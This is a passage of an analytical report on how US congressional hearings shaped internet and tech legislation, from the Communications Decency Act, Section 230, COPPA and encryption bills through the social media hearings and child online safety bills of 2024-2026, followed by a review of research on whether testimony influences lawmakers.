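Grassley's hearing on July 24, 1995, was about his own bill, which would have punished online services that knowingly transmitted indecent material to minors (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Cyberporn and Children*, 1995). Nine witnesses appeared in three panels and had five minutes each. The first panel was a 15-year-old girl who said the operator of a Florida bulletin board had stalked her, and two mothers whose children had come across sexual material online.

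The Center for Democracy and Technology's *CDT report on Senate and House hearings on Online Pornography* (1995) gives the fullest account of the questioning, though it is an opponent's version, since the Center's director testified against the bill. Senator Patrick Leahy asked the girl's stepfather about the police, who were already investigating and had not told the family that the law was inadequate. Barry Crimmins, a children's advocate who had found child pornography on America Online, agreed with Leahy that existing law already banned it and that more vigorous enforcement would help. Their testimony was good evidence that children were being harmed, but weak evidence that Congress needed to create a new crime to stop it.

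Two days later, two subcommittees of the House Science Committee called different witnesses and discussed a different remedy. The president of SurfWatch demonstrated software that parents could use to block websites. Three law enforcement witnesses, the first to testify on this issue, all said that current law was sufficient. Mike Geraghty, a New Jersey state trooper, said, "The laws are good, we have to learn how to enforce them." According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, no subcommittee member spoke in favor of the Senate's bill. But the Science Committee was not in charge of the legislation, so it could not rewrite the bill.

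### How Section 230 entered the law

Speaker Newt Gingrich had denounced Exon's Senate amendment as a violation of free speech. On June 30 Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a House alternative, the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act. Earlier that year a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what its users posted, partly because it screened their messages, which gave companies a reason not to screen anything. Cox and Wyden proposed that the law should not treat an online service as the publisher of other people's material, and that a service should be free to remove offensive material in good faith. The bill encouraged companies to clean up their services and shielded them from lawsuits, so its sponsors could present it as both child protection and support for a new industry.

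An EFF timeline shows that Cox and Wyden's bill went to a House telecommunications subcommittee on July 10 and never left it. They instead had the House add their text to its telecommunications bill during floor debate on August 4. House and Senate negotiators then kept both the criminal penalties for indecency and the protection from lawsuits, which became Section 230. President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on February 8, 1996.

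Neither provision had its own committee hearing before its chamber voted on it. Grassley's bill had a hearing but never became law.

Civil liberties groups, libraries and online companies challenged the indecency provisions immediately. Three federal judges in Philadelphia heard evidence on five days in March and April 1996. According to the court's opinion, reproduced by the EFF, the two sides agreed on many of the facts in advance and submitted testimony in writing, so lawyers could spend most of the hearings cross-examining witnesses. In their Supreme Court brief, published by the Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition (CIEC), the challengers argued that the judges had made the kind of inquiry Congress had not.

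The Philadelphia judges blocked enforcement, and on June 26, 1997, the Supreme Court ruled against the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that in keeping indecent material from children, Congress had suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. He also noted that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions that became law. Their main defect was that they were too broad. Hearings alone would not have fixed that, though prosecutors and engineers might have persuaded senators to write a narrower text. Exon argued in a law journal that the judges in Philadelphia had been wrong to rely on the lack of an effective way to check a user's age, because engineers could change how the internet worked. Nobody had challenged Section 230 in the case, so it stayed in force, and two decades later it became a main subject of the child-safety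 hearings on social media.

### A survey and a narrow law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, came to Congress with better evidence. In March 1998 its staff surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites, including 212 aimed at children. The FTC reported in June that more than 85 percent of the sites collected personal information, and that only 14 percent of those in its random sample gave any notice of what they did with it. Among the children's sites, 89 percent collected personal information. Only 23 percent told children to ask a parent first, according to Tech Monitor, and fewer than 8 percent notified parents.

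Unlike Rimm, the FTC drew conclusions about the same kind of site it had sampled, and anyone could check its findings by opening the websites. The survey counted how many sites collected data but did not measure the resulting harm. To make the case for harm, the FTC argued that children are easier to persuade and that a website can reach them without going through their parents. It also cited a 1997 poll in which 72 percent of parents whose children used the internet objected to sites asking for a child's name and address.

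The Commission immediately asked for a law on children's data but put off its recommendations for adults. In July it told Congress that industry's efforts to regulate itself were promising but faced considerable barriers (FTC, 1998). In September it testified in favor of a bill, S. 2326, again citing the survey. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October, four months after the report. The act requires websites directed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting the children's personal information.

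Adult privacy is a useful comparison because the FTC had studied it in the same survey and found much the same behavior. In 1999 a majority of the Commission recommended giving self-regulation more time, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online*. In 2000 the Commission surveyed 91 of the 100 busiest sites, as well as a random sample, and then asked Congress for a general law. Congress did not pass one, so good survey data was not enough by itself to produce legislation. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission had asked only for a children's law in 1998, so lawmakers did not have to choose between the two that year.

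### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption, and the Clinton administration promoted "key recovery," in which a third party would keep a spare key that police could obtain with legal authority. The industry had rejected an earlier plan, the Clipper Chip, under which the government would have held the spare keys. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, introduced in the House in 1997, would have affirmed Americans' right to use and sell encryption and relaxed the export controls.

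A House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on March 20, 1997, with government officials on the first panel. Other witnesses disputed both the officials' facts and their conclusions. The police had argued that the government's policy helped prevent crime, but in *Prepared Statement of Jerry Berman* (Berman 1997), the director of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it denied people tools they needed to prevent crime. Netscape's general counsel spoke for two trade associations in *Prepared Statement of Roberta Katz* (Katz 1997). Philip Karn, an engineer who was suing the government over its export rules, sent the subcommittee a written rebuttal, *Additional Comments of Philip R. Karn, Jr* (Karn 1997). Officials had stressed the need for a system to manage keys, and Karn replied that civilians already had a thriving one.

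Several members of Congress had doubts too, and at a House hearing on the bill that year they called key recovery unworkable because it would need other countries' cooperation (Madsen 1997, *A “Stumbling” US Encryption Policy*). In September, the Justice Department told a House commerce subcommittee that much of the world was coming to agree on key recovery (Litt 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*).

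The House Judiciary Committee approved the SAFE Act in May 1997, but four other committees also had jurisdiction over it. The International Relations Committee's July report included dissenting views. The Intelligence Committee replaced the text with its own version, which added sections on key management and unlawful uses of encryption (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Report 105-108*, 1997). The House never voted on the bill. By July 1998, seven encryption bills were before Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (1998). Sponsors reintroduced the SAFE Act in 1999, and committees held more hearings, but it failed again.

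Neither side got a law passed, but the industry got most of what it wanted. In January 2000 the administration lifted most of the export restrictions by regulation, and Congress never required people to hand over a copy of their encryption keys. Hearings may have helped by keeping expert objections in public view. The administration had other reasons to retreat, including foreign companies selling strong encryption and lawsuits like Karn's.

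### Why the children's laws passed

The strength of the evidence does not explain which bills passed. Senators approved the Communications Decency Act based on a folder of pictures. The encryption hearings included some of the most technical testimony but led to no law.

The bills that passed had a goal that no witness would oppose. In 1995 Exon and his House opponents agreed on protecting children but disagreed about how to do it. The encryption debate had no such shared goal. Police and software companies each said they were preventing crime, and each side had committees willing to defend it.

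Supporters of the children's measures also attached them to legislation that Congress was likely to pass anyway. The Communications Decency Act and Section 230 were small parts of the telecommunications bill, and the children's privacy law was part of a huge spending act in October 1998. The spending act also contained the Child Online Protection Act, a second attempt to keep online pornography from minors, which courts blocked before it took effect. Supporters of the SAFE Act had to get a separate bill through five House committees. The administration also opposed that bill, whereas the FTC had asked for the children's privacy law.

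Commercial growth also led to laws, but they mostly limited what government could do. Examples include Section 230 and a temporary ban on new internet access taxes that Congress put in the same 1998 spending act. Congress could pass both these laws and the child protection measures because it rarely had to choose between them.

Each child protection measure passed as part of a larger bill, so it is unclear from these cases how much the issue itself contributed to passage and how much the larger bill did. Evidence probably mattered more after the laws passed. The indecency provisions lasted less than 17 months, and courts blocked their enforcement for most of that time, while the children's privacy law survived. The privacy law was also easier to defend because it regulates how companies collect data without restricting what adults can publish.

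## What executives, whistleblowers and parents achieved on social media

Facebook opened eight years after Section 230 became law, and it had more than two billion users when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first testified to Congress in April 2018. Over the next six years, committees questioned executives who defended their companies and former employees who disclosed internal research. Parents whose children had died also attended hearings, sometimes as witnesses but more often in the audience.

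### Zuckerberg and user control

Zuckerberg came to Washington because of Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. About 300,000 Facebook users had installed a researcher's personality quiz. Facebook's rules let the quiz collect data about those users' friends too, and the researcher gave Cambridge Analytica data on up to 87 million people. On April 10, 44 senators from the Judiciary and Commerce committees questioned Zuckerberg for nearly five hours. A House committee questioned him the next day.

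Senators asked how the data had got out, whether Facebook tracked people who had logged out, and whether it was a monopoly. When Orrin Hatch of Utah asked how the company could survive if users did not pay, Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads." Each senator had five minutes, which left little time for follow-up questions, and Zuckerberg often promised that his staff would send details later.

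Mark Zuckerberg apologized for the Cambridge Analytica scandal and kept returning to the idea that people own what they post and control who sees it. On that view, privacy problems come from missing or confusing settings, and better settings fix them. That view fit the scandal poorly, because for every person who installed the quiz, the researcher could reach the data of nearly 300 others, most of whom had never heard of the quiz.

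Other executives also presented privacy as a matter of user control. For his 2021 book *Industry Unbound*, law professor Ari Waldman counted more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 and found that industry executives did so at every one. Waldman argues that this narrow definition lets companies honestly say they care about privacy while doing little to improve it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) draws on his finding in a study of later hearings.

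Waldman also found the industry's thinking in FTC reports and guidance, which often deferred to industry best practices and suggested them as ways to meet the agency's standards. A company that followed common practice could therefore expect the regulator to accept it. But the influence probably ran in both directions. In its 1998 survey, years before Facebook existed, the FTC had already judged websites partly by whether they told visitors what they collected. People also moved between the two sides. Julie Brill, a former FTC commissioner who had become a senior lawyer at Microsoft, testified at a Senate Commerce hearing in December 2019. The hearing's stated purpose included giving consumers more "choice, and control," according to McDermott+'s *Examining Legislative Proposals to Protect Consumer Privacy Data* (2019). Waldman's count is good evidence that executives were consistent, but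 weaker evidence that they gave regulators the idea.

The choice of witnesses reinforced this framing. When the Commerce Committee began work on a national privacy law in September 2018, it called only AT&T, Apple, Amazon, Charter, Google and Twitter. All six supported a federal law that would override California's new privacy act, and EFF (2018) complained that nobody spoke for consumers. MeriTalk reported that John Thune, the committee's chair, insisted that the industry would not write the law. The next month, the committee heard about the European and Californian rules.

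Congress has not passed a general privacy law since Zuckerberg testified. California passed one in June 2018, less than three months after his testimony. The FTC had opened an investigation of Facebook before the hearings, and in July 2019 it fined the company $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy settlement. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the new terms did not change the company's business model.

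### Haugen and what the company knew

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook as a product manager for about two years and copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and messages before she left in 2021. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September. On October 5 she was the only witness at a hearing of a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired.

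Senators of both parties asked Haugen what Facebook knew about how its Instagram app affected teenagers, how its software chose what people saw, and what Congress should do. She blamed the design of the products, chiefly the ranking of posts by how much reaction they were likely to get. If she was right, users could not remove the danger by changing their privacy settings. She wanted Congress to give outside researchers access to company data, create a specialist regulator, and change Section 230 to make companies answerable for how they rank posts.

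Before Haugen, a senator who thought Instagram harmed girls had to cite outside studies, and an executive could cite others in reply. In March 2021, for example, Zuckerberg told a House committee that research showed social apps could benefit mental health. Haugen's papers included a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Scientists could still disagree about how much overall harm Instagram did, but the company could no longer plausibly claim that nobody had warned it. This also matters in court, because a company that hides a danger it knows about may have deceived its customers even if experts dispute its size.

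The leaked Facebook slide is much weaker as evidence of harm. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, that the girls were reporting their own impressions, and that some of its studies were small. It also said that teenagers with other problems, such as loneliness, more often said that Instagram helped. Leakers also choose which documents to copy, and a company that expects leaks may stop asking its researchers awkward questions.

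On the day Haugen testified, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director then consulting for the company, emailed Zuckerberg about a survey of young users' bad experiences on Instagram. In November 2023 Béjar described that survey to Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee. His testimony gave senators a second insider's account, this time from someone who had taken his concerns directly to the chief executive.

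After Haugen's hearing, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opened an investigation of Instagram in November 2021. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February, and the Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in July. But it's hard to separate the hearing's effects from those of the newspaper stories. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, trace the states' investigation to the 2021 press reports. The company had also paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram a week before Haugen testified. The stories would probably have prompted the investigation without her testimony. The hearing mattered more for the bill, whose sponsors were the subcommittee's chair and its senior Republican.

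### Five chief executives and the families behind them

On January 31, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. The witnesses were Zuckerberg, whose company was now called Meta, and the chief executives of TikTok, Snap, X and Discord. The committee had to subpoena the last three. Families sat behind them, holding photographs of children who had died after bullying, sexual blackmail or drug deals on social media. The parents did not testify that day, though some had done so earlier. Kristin Bride, whose son killed himself after users of anonymous messaging apps bullied him, testified before the same committee in February 2023.

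Senators spent more time on who was to blame than on how the products worked. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina told the executives that they had blood on their hands. Josh Hawley asked Zuckerberg whether he had compensated any victims and whether he would apologize. Zuckerberg stood, turned to the families and said he was sorry for what they had been through, but did not accept that his company had caused it. Blumenthal asked each executive whether they supported the Kids Online Safety Act. The heads of Snap and X did, and the other three wanted changes or would not commit. Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked TikTok's chief executive, who is Singaporean, about ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

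In this frame, the companies were to blame for harming the families, and the remedy was to let families sue. In 2023 the committee had approved a bill to weaken the companies' protection under Section 230 in cases of child sexual abuse, but the full Senate had not voted on it.

More legislation advanced in the months after this hearing than after either of the other two, though not always because of it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, but lawmakers justified it on national security grounds. In May President Biden signed a law requiring platforms to report the trafficking and online enticement of children, which the Senate had passed the previous December, before the hearing. The parents' influence is clearest in the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed in July. They had been visiting senators' offices for well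 over a year, so their influence did not depend on testifying.

### A narrow law on fake images

The best example of testimony that matched a law came from a much smaller event, a field hearing in Dallas in June 2024 held by Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, described how a classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. She and her mother had spent months trying to get them removed from Snapchat.

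Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had just introduced the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it without objection in December 2024, but the House ran out of time to vote on it. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

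Berry and her mother had described a failure to remove images, and the law required companies to remove such images. Almost nobody defends this kind of material, and Meta and other large companies supported the law. Civil liberties groups warned that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to suppress lawful speech, but they persuaded only two House members. Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for the bill in early 2025, which may explain why the House acted then and not the year before. The testimony made the problem concrete, but it is less clear that it was the reason the bill passed.

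A related bill that would let people sue over fake intimate images of themselves passed the Senate in January 2026, but sympathetic witnesses were not enough to get it through the House. The House still had not taken it up in November, when the television personality Paris Hilton joined other advocates at a press conference to demand a vote (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

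### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, an obligation known as a duty of care. It is the closest Congress has come to writing Haugen's account of the problem into law, because it makes companies responsible for the design of their products. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, as Legis1 notes, together with privacy rules for children and teenagers. House leaders worried that the bill would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, and it expired when that Congress ended.

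Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. In 2026 the House wrote a competing bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which leaves out the duty of care.

| | Kids Online Safety Act (Senate) | KIDS Act (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | A duty of care to prevent harm to minors | "Reasonable" policies and procedures to address harm |
| Harms it names | Include eating disorders, depression, and anxiety linked to compulsive use | Include threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs |
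| Progress in 2026 | Commerce Committee approved it on August 5 | House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29 |

Party disagreement caused part of the delay in the House. In March, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act on a party-line vote. That version would have overridden many state laws. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, then negotiated a version that lets states pass stricter rules, including their own duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). After that, the main dispute was between the House and Senate.

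Supporters of the Senate bill think the House standard is too weak to change what companies do. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, told a briefing that it could even protect companies in court, at a time when their own documents showed they knew about the harms. Opponents of the Senate bill object on free speech grounds. A platform can't reduce the risk of depression without deciding which posts are depressing, so a duty to prevent that harm may become a duty to remove lawful posts. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this argument, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). Sponsors reply that the bill is about features such as endless scrolling. That answer works for features that have the same effect whatever the posts contain, but less well for a ranking system, which has to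 treat some posts differently from others.

After parents rallied at the Capitol in May 2026, Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, promised a vote. The committee approved the bill by voice vote in August as parents held up pictures of their children. Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of each chamber called the duty of care a red line. The bill does not appear to have moved since. In early December 2026, its supporters had only weeks left to pass it before a new Congress meets in January, when it would have to start again.

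### States and courts move faster

State legislatures passed their own child safety laws while Congress debated, but judges often struck them down for restricting speech, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). Lawsuits achieved more. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of designing features that addict children and concealing the danger. They also said it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the 1998 federal children's privacy law.

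Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for failing to protect users from child predators, and by August a judge had raised the total to about $942 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. In Los Angeles, jurors awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and others discussed how to attract and keep young users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Haugen could give senators only what she had copied, but plaintiffs in a lawsuit can use discovery, which makes each side hand over relevant records, and can question executives under oath for hours instead of the five minutes a senator gets.

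The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, and Béjar testified in its first week. On August 26 Meta settled with every state except New Mexico and Florida, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported on August 28 that a federal judge had approved the main agreement.

Some of the settlement's terms go further than the Senate bill would. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. Only a parent can lift the time limits, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies. Béjar objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and Florida's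 attorney general thought the payments were far too small. The agreement binds only Meta, and about $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying settlements of their own.

Blackburn and Blumenthal called the Meta settlement a first step and said Congress still had to set rules for every platform, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026). In the 1970s, drug companies' voluntary compliance with the recombinant DNA guidelines made a law look less necessary. A settlement with the largest company could have the same effect, though it also weakens the argument that such limits are impractical.

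State attorneys general had also broken the deadlock over tobacco. In both cases they had an advantage over a committee chair, because a lawsuit needs no majority and a defendant cannot end it by persuading a few legislators. But the states' social media case began with documents that a whistleblower had made public, and Congress had passed one of the laws they enforced.

### Why so many hearings and so few laws

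One explanation is that companies lobbied against the bills and lawmakers disagreed about the remedy. Meta alone reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), Zuckerberg attended a meeting in the office of Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, in March 2026, the day after the Los Angeles verdict. Nothing public establishes what they discussed. The House also removed the provision that would have exposed companies to the most legal risk, as would be expected if the lobbying had succeeded.

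But organizations with no obvious stake in Meta's profits opposed the same provision because of its effect on speech, and 91 senators voted for it despite the lobbying. The split over general privacy law was closer to a party one. Republicans mostly wanted a national law to replace state laws, while Democrats wanted people to be able to sue. A House committee approved a compromise by 53 to 2 in 2022, but House leaders never brought it to a vote. Lobbying is easier when members already disagree, because lobbyists need only help one side hold out.

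The other explanation is that members used the hearings mainly for publicity. Much of the January 2024 hearing fits this explanation. Hawley's demand for an apology made the evening news but produced no information, and political scientists have found that speeches at hearings can win votes in elections. Senators may also vote for a bill for publicity if they expect the House to stop it. But if publicity were the whole purpose, Blackburn and Blumenthal would have had little reason to spend more than four years rewriting one bill and forcing votes on it.

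The desire for publicity helps explain why there were so many hearings, because a committee can hold one without settling anything. It does not explain why the bills failed. At least for the Kids Online Safety Act, the cause was disagreement over the duty of care. The Take It Down Act supports this explanation, since it drew just as much publicity but became law without a comparable dispute over the remedy.

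A single hearing can also serve both purposes. On November 17, 2026, Hawley and Richard Durbin held a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox, at which survivors described abuse. The day before, the two senators had introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, explained why a 2022 law on arbitration and sexual assault left a gap that Roblox could use. Another of the senators' bills, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, was already part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. The child protection measures of the 1990s had also passed inside larger bills. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to pass the defense bill before the session ended.

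## Which kinds of testimony move lawmakers

Congress passed the Take It Down Act after Elliston Berry testified, but it might have passed the bill without her testimony, so single cases like this cannot show how much testimony matters. Researchers who have compared many witnesses use "influence" to mean at least four things: a committee invites a witness, lawmakers cite the research a witness relies on, a committee rewrites a bill as a witness suggested, or a member votes differently. There is much more evidence about invitations and citations than about votes.

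### Invitations

Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club organize protests and also produce research. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* describes a study of every organization that testified at House hearings on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014. On average, about one more environmental group testified at hearings on a specific bill than at hearings exploring a subject, a larger increase than for other kinds of organization. The researchers concluded that committees turn to groups with expertise when they are writing a law.

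Ban and colleagues' data suggest another explanation. When there was a bill, membership associations made up a larger share of the witnesses, while the share from universities and think tanks fell. If committees mainly wanted expertise at that stage, researchers should have gained too. Environmental groups have both members and scientists, so counting their appearances cannot show whether they were invited for their members or their expertise. The study also defined environmental groups broadly. The four witnesses it counted at a July 2011 hearing on three conservation bills included one from Safari Club International, a hunters' organization, and one from a foundation named after the actor Ian Somerhalder.

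Getting to testify also doesn't mean that a group will influence a bill. In *Impact of Interest Group Testimony on Lawmaking in Congress*, Kasniunas (2009) used lobbying records to identify groups that tried to testify before House committees from 1997 to 2004. Groups with more resources were more likely to succeed. Kasniunas then coded the recommendations that groups made to six committees and checked whether the committees adopted them. Adoption depended on the committee's ideology and partisanship and the chair's experience, but not on the groups' resources. Most groups had little success in changing bills.

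### Citations

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, matched the references in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing records to a database of 122 million publications. Documents from committees run by Democrats were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees run by Republicans.

Committees differ in many ways besides party, so Furnas and colleagues also followed the same committees when party control changed. When Democrats took over from Republicans, a committee's documents contained on average 188 more scientific citations in the next two-year Congress. The researchers found no similar change in the two Congresses before the switch. The party difference also remained when they compared documents with very similar content.

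The two parties rarely cited the same research. Only 5.5 percent of the papers that committees cited were cited under both Democratic and Republican control. This is partly because two parties cannot share a paper that only one document cites, but the overlap was also lower than expected among papers with two or more citations. Furnas and Wang (2026) combined committee and think tank documents in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*. Of nearly 200,000 papers, both sides cited 6.7 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*.

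Distrust may explain some of the gap. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in politics and government, 96 percent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. The choice of witnesses could also explain some of it, because hearing records include witnesses' written statements, and a citation may come from someone the chair invited rather than a member. A committee may also cite a paper to defend a decision it has already made, so the citations show which evidence each party's committees put on the record, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

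### Changes to a bill

Burstein (2014), in *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation*, reports that advocacy had virtually no impact on whether Congress changed policy. That result covered advocacy that had appeared in print. Burstein thought hearings might be different because members ask for testimony and can question witnesses, and many theorists think advocates gain influence by offering useful information. The null result still means that a new law following a visible campaign is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

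Carlson (2025), in *Statutes and Special Interests*, found evidence of witnesses' influence in the amendments to bills. The study covers 2,137 witnesses at hearings on 108 bills about Native American affairs in the 1981–82 and 1999–2000 Congresses. Carlson compared what advocates asked for with the amendments members later proposed, and found similar and sometimes identical language. Bills were far more likely to become law when advocates had influence at the hearing stage.

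Identical wording in testimony and a bill is better evidence of influence than a shared topic because it seldom arises by chance. But an advocacy group and a member's staff may have agreed on the text before the hearing, in which case the testimony only put their agreement on the record. The link between adopted wording and enactment could also arise because members have more reason to improve a bill they already expect to pass. Most bills about tribal affairs attract little national attention, so a well-prepared witness may have had few opponents, while witnesses testifying about social media or AI usually have many.

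Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, tried to automate the comparison of testimony with changes to a bill. They used a language model to compare a 2017 nuclear waste bill as introduced, the transcript of a later hearing, and the version a committee then reported. The model grouped the edits into nine changes and found 96 cases in which a speech was relevant to a change. It then scored each speech from 0 to 3 on how early the speaker raised the idea, how much the speech added, and how closely the new text matched it.

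Fourteen of the 96 cases scored at least 2 on all three scales. Where there was some match, the most common link was that the speaker had described the problem in the way the new text treated it. In the only case with nearly the same wording, a Nevada official had warned that temporary storage must not release the federal government from its duty to dispose of the waste permanently, and the revised bill included a clause to that effect. Drafters often add such clauses, so even this match may not have resulted from the testimony.

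Bosley and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and it should be treated as no more than that. They have not yet checked the model's scores against human readers' scores. None of the nine changes dealt with a political question, such as who would get money or a veto, so the finding that all the relevant speeches concerned technical changes gives only limited support to the idea that committees listen to experts. The paper also gives two names for the subcommittee that held the hearing, so it is unclear whether the members who heard the testimony also revised the bill.

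### Votes

*Hearing from all sides* (Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues, 2015) reports on telephone interviews conducted in 2012 with a random sample of state legislators, 862 of whom described how committee testimony influenced their decisions and what about it mattered. About 81 percent implied that it had some influence. Most of these treated it as one factor among several, and some said its influence depended on things like whether they had already made up their minds. The most common effect was greater awareness of an issue, and only 6 percent said that testimony changed their votes.

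The 6 percent could be too low because the questions were open-ended, so it counts only legislators who brought up their votes without prompting. Others may have changed a vote and not mentioned it. The figure could also be too high because legislators like to appear open-minded. Moreland-Russell and colleagues had no voting records to check the answers against.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, avoided this problem with an experiment. Working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a Southern state legislature. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that about 75 legislators took part. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive information about particular bills, so differences in their later positions could not be explained by which legislators tend to seek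 out briefings. Zelizer concluded that policy information can change the positions legislators take. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it comes from private meetings arranged by a caucus, whereas a hearing has cameras, opponents and a time limit.

### The case that hearings are theater

The political scientist Ralph Huitt studied the Senate Banking and Currency Committee's hearings on extending wartime price controls and reported in 1954 that the senators had arrived with their minds made up. They accepted facts that fitted their view and challenged or ignored the rest, and they used their questions to help friendly witnesses and trip up hostile ones. Many later scholars have described hearings in similar terms.

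Ju Yeon Park, who also worked with Ban on the witness data, measured this behavior in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* by scoring about a million statements by House members at 12,820 hearings from 1997 to 2016. The scores run from 0 to 100. At one end of the scale are grandstanding statements, in which a member praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on a policy, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. At the other end are statements in which a member describes facts or asks for them. The scores come from models that learned from online workers' comparisons, much as in the newer measure of analytical testimony, and had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' judgments.

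The same member grandstanded more when in the minority than when in the majority. On the 100-point scale, the difference was 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 points when the majority's party also held the White House. These effects are modest, since a typical member's score varied by about 4.3 points between Congresses. Grandstanding was also more common on committees whose ordinary members have little power to write laws, either because the chair introduces the important bills or because the president dominates the subject. Park attributes this to members using speeches to appeal to voters when they cannot deliver legislation. Statements by the chair scored more than 4 points lower than those of other members.

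Members also seem to gain votes from grandstanding. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park used the scores to test whether voters reward it. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) reports Park's finding that a member's vote share tends to rise after a Congress in which the member grandstanded more than before. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how a law is working. A new technology usually reaches Congress as a problem, so its early hearings are the most likely to draw grandstanding.

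However, Park's measure can't show that hearings are mostly theater. It ranks statements against one another, so it can't show what share are grandstanding. It also counts taking a position as grandstanding, even if the member has listened to the evidence and has good reasons. Park's results don't fit Huitt's explanation well either. If disagreement makes members perform, they should grandstand more on committees whose parties are further apart, but they scored about a point lower there. This is not a direct test, because Park included polarization only to hold it constant.

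Some members have reasons to engage with the details. Ban and colleagues took the idea of analytical testimony from Kevin Esterling's work on expertise in Congress. His *Buying Expertise* (2007) studied how members behaved at hearings on Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans. It estimated each member's capacity for policy analysis as a latent variable, meaning one that researchers must infer because they cannot observe it directly. Members with more of this capacity used more analytical language, spent less time on the symbolic questions that interest constituents, and received more money from interest groups. Donors may therefore reward expertise, while voters may reward attention to symbolic questions. But groups also give to members who have power over their business, and those members may have better staff and so ask better questions.

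Hostile questioning does not necessarily yield less information. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff judge exchanges between members and witnesses separately for confrontation and for information. Members of the president's party were less confrontational than other members but drew out the same amount of information.

### How a biased committee can inform the chamber

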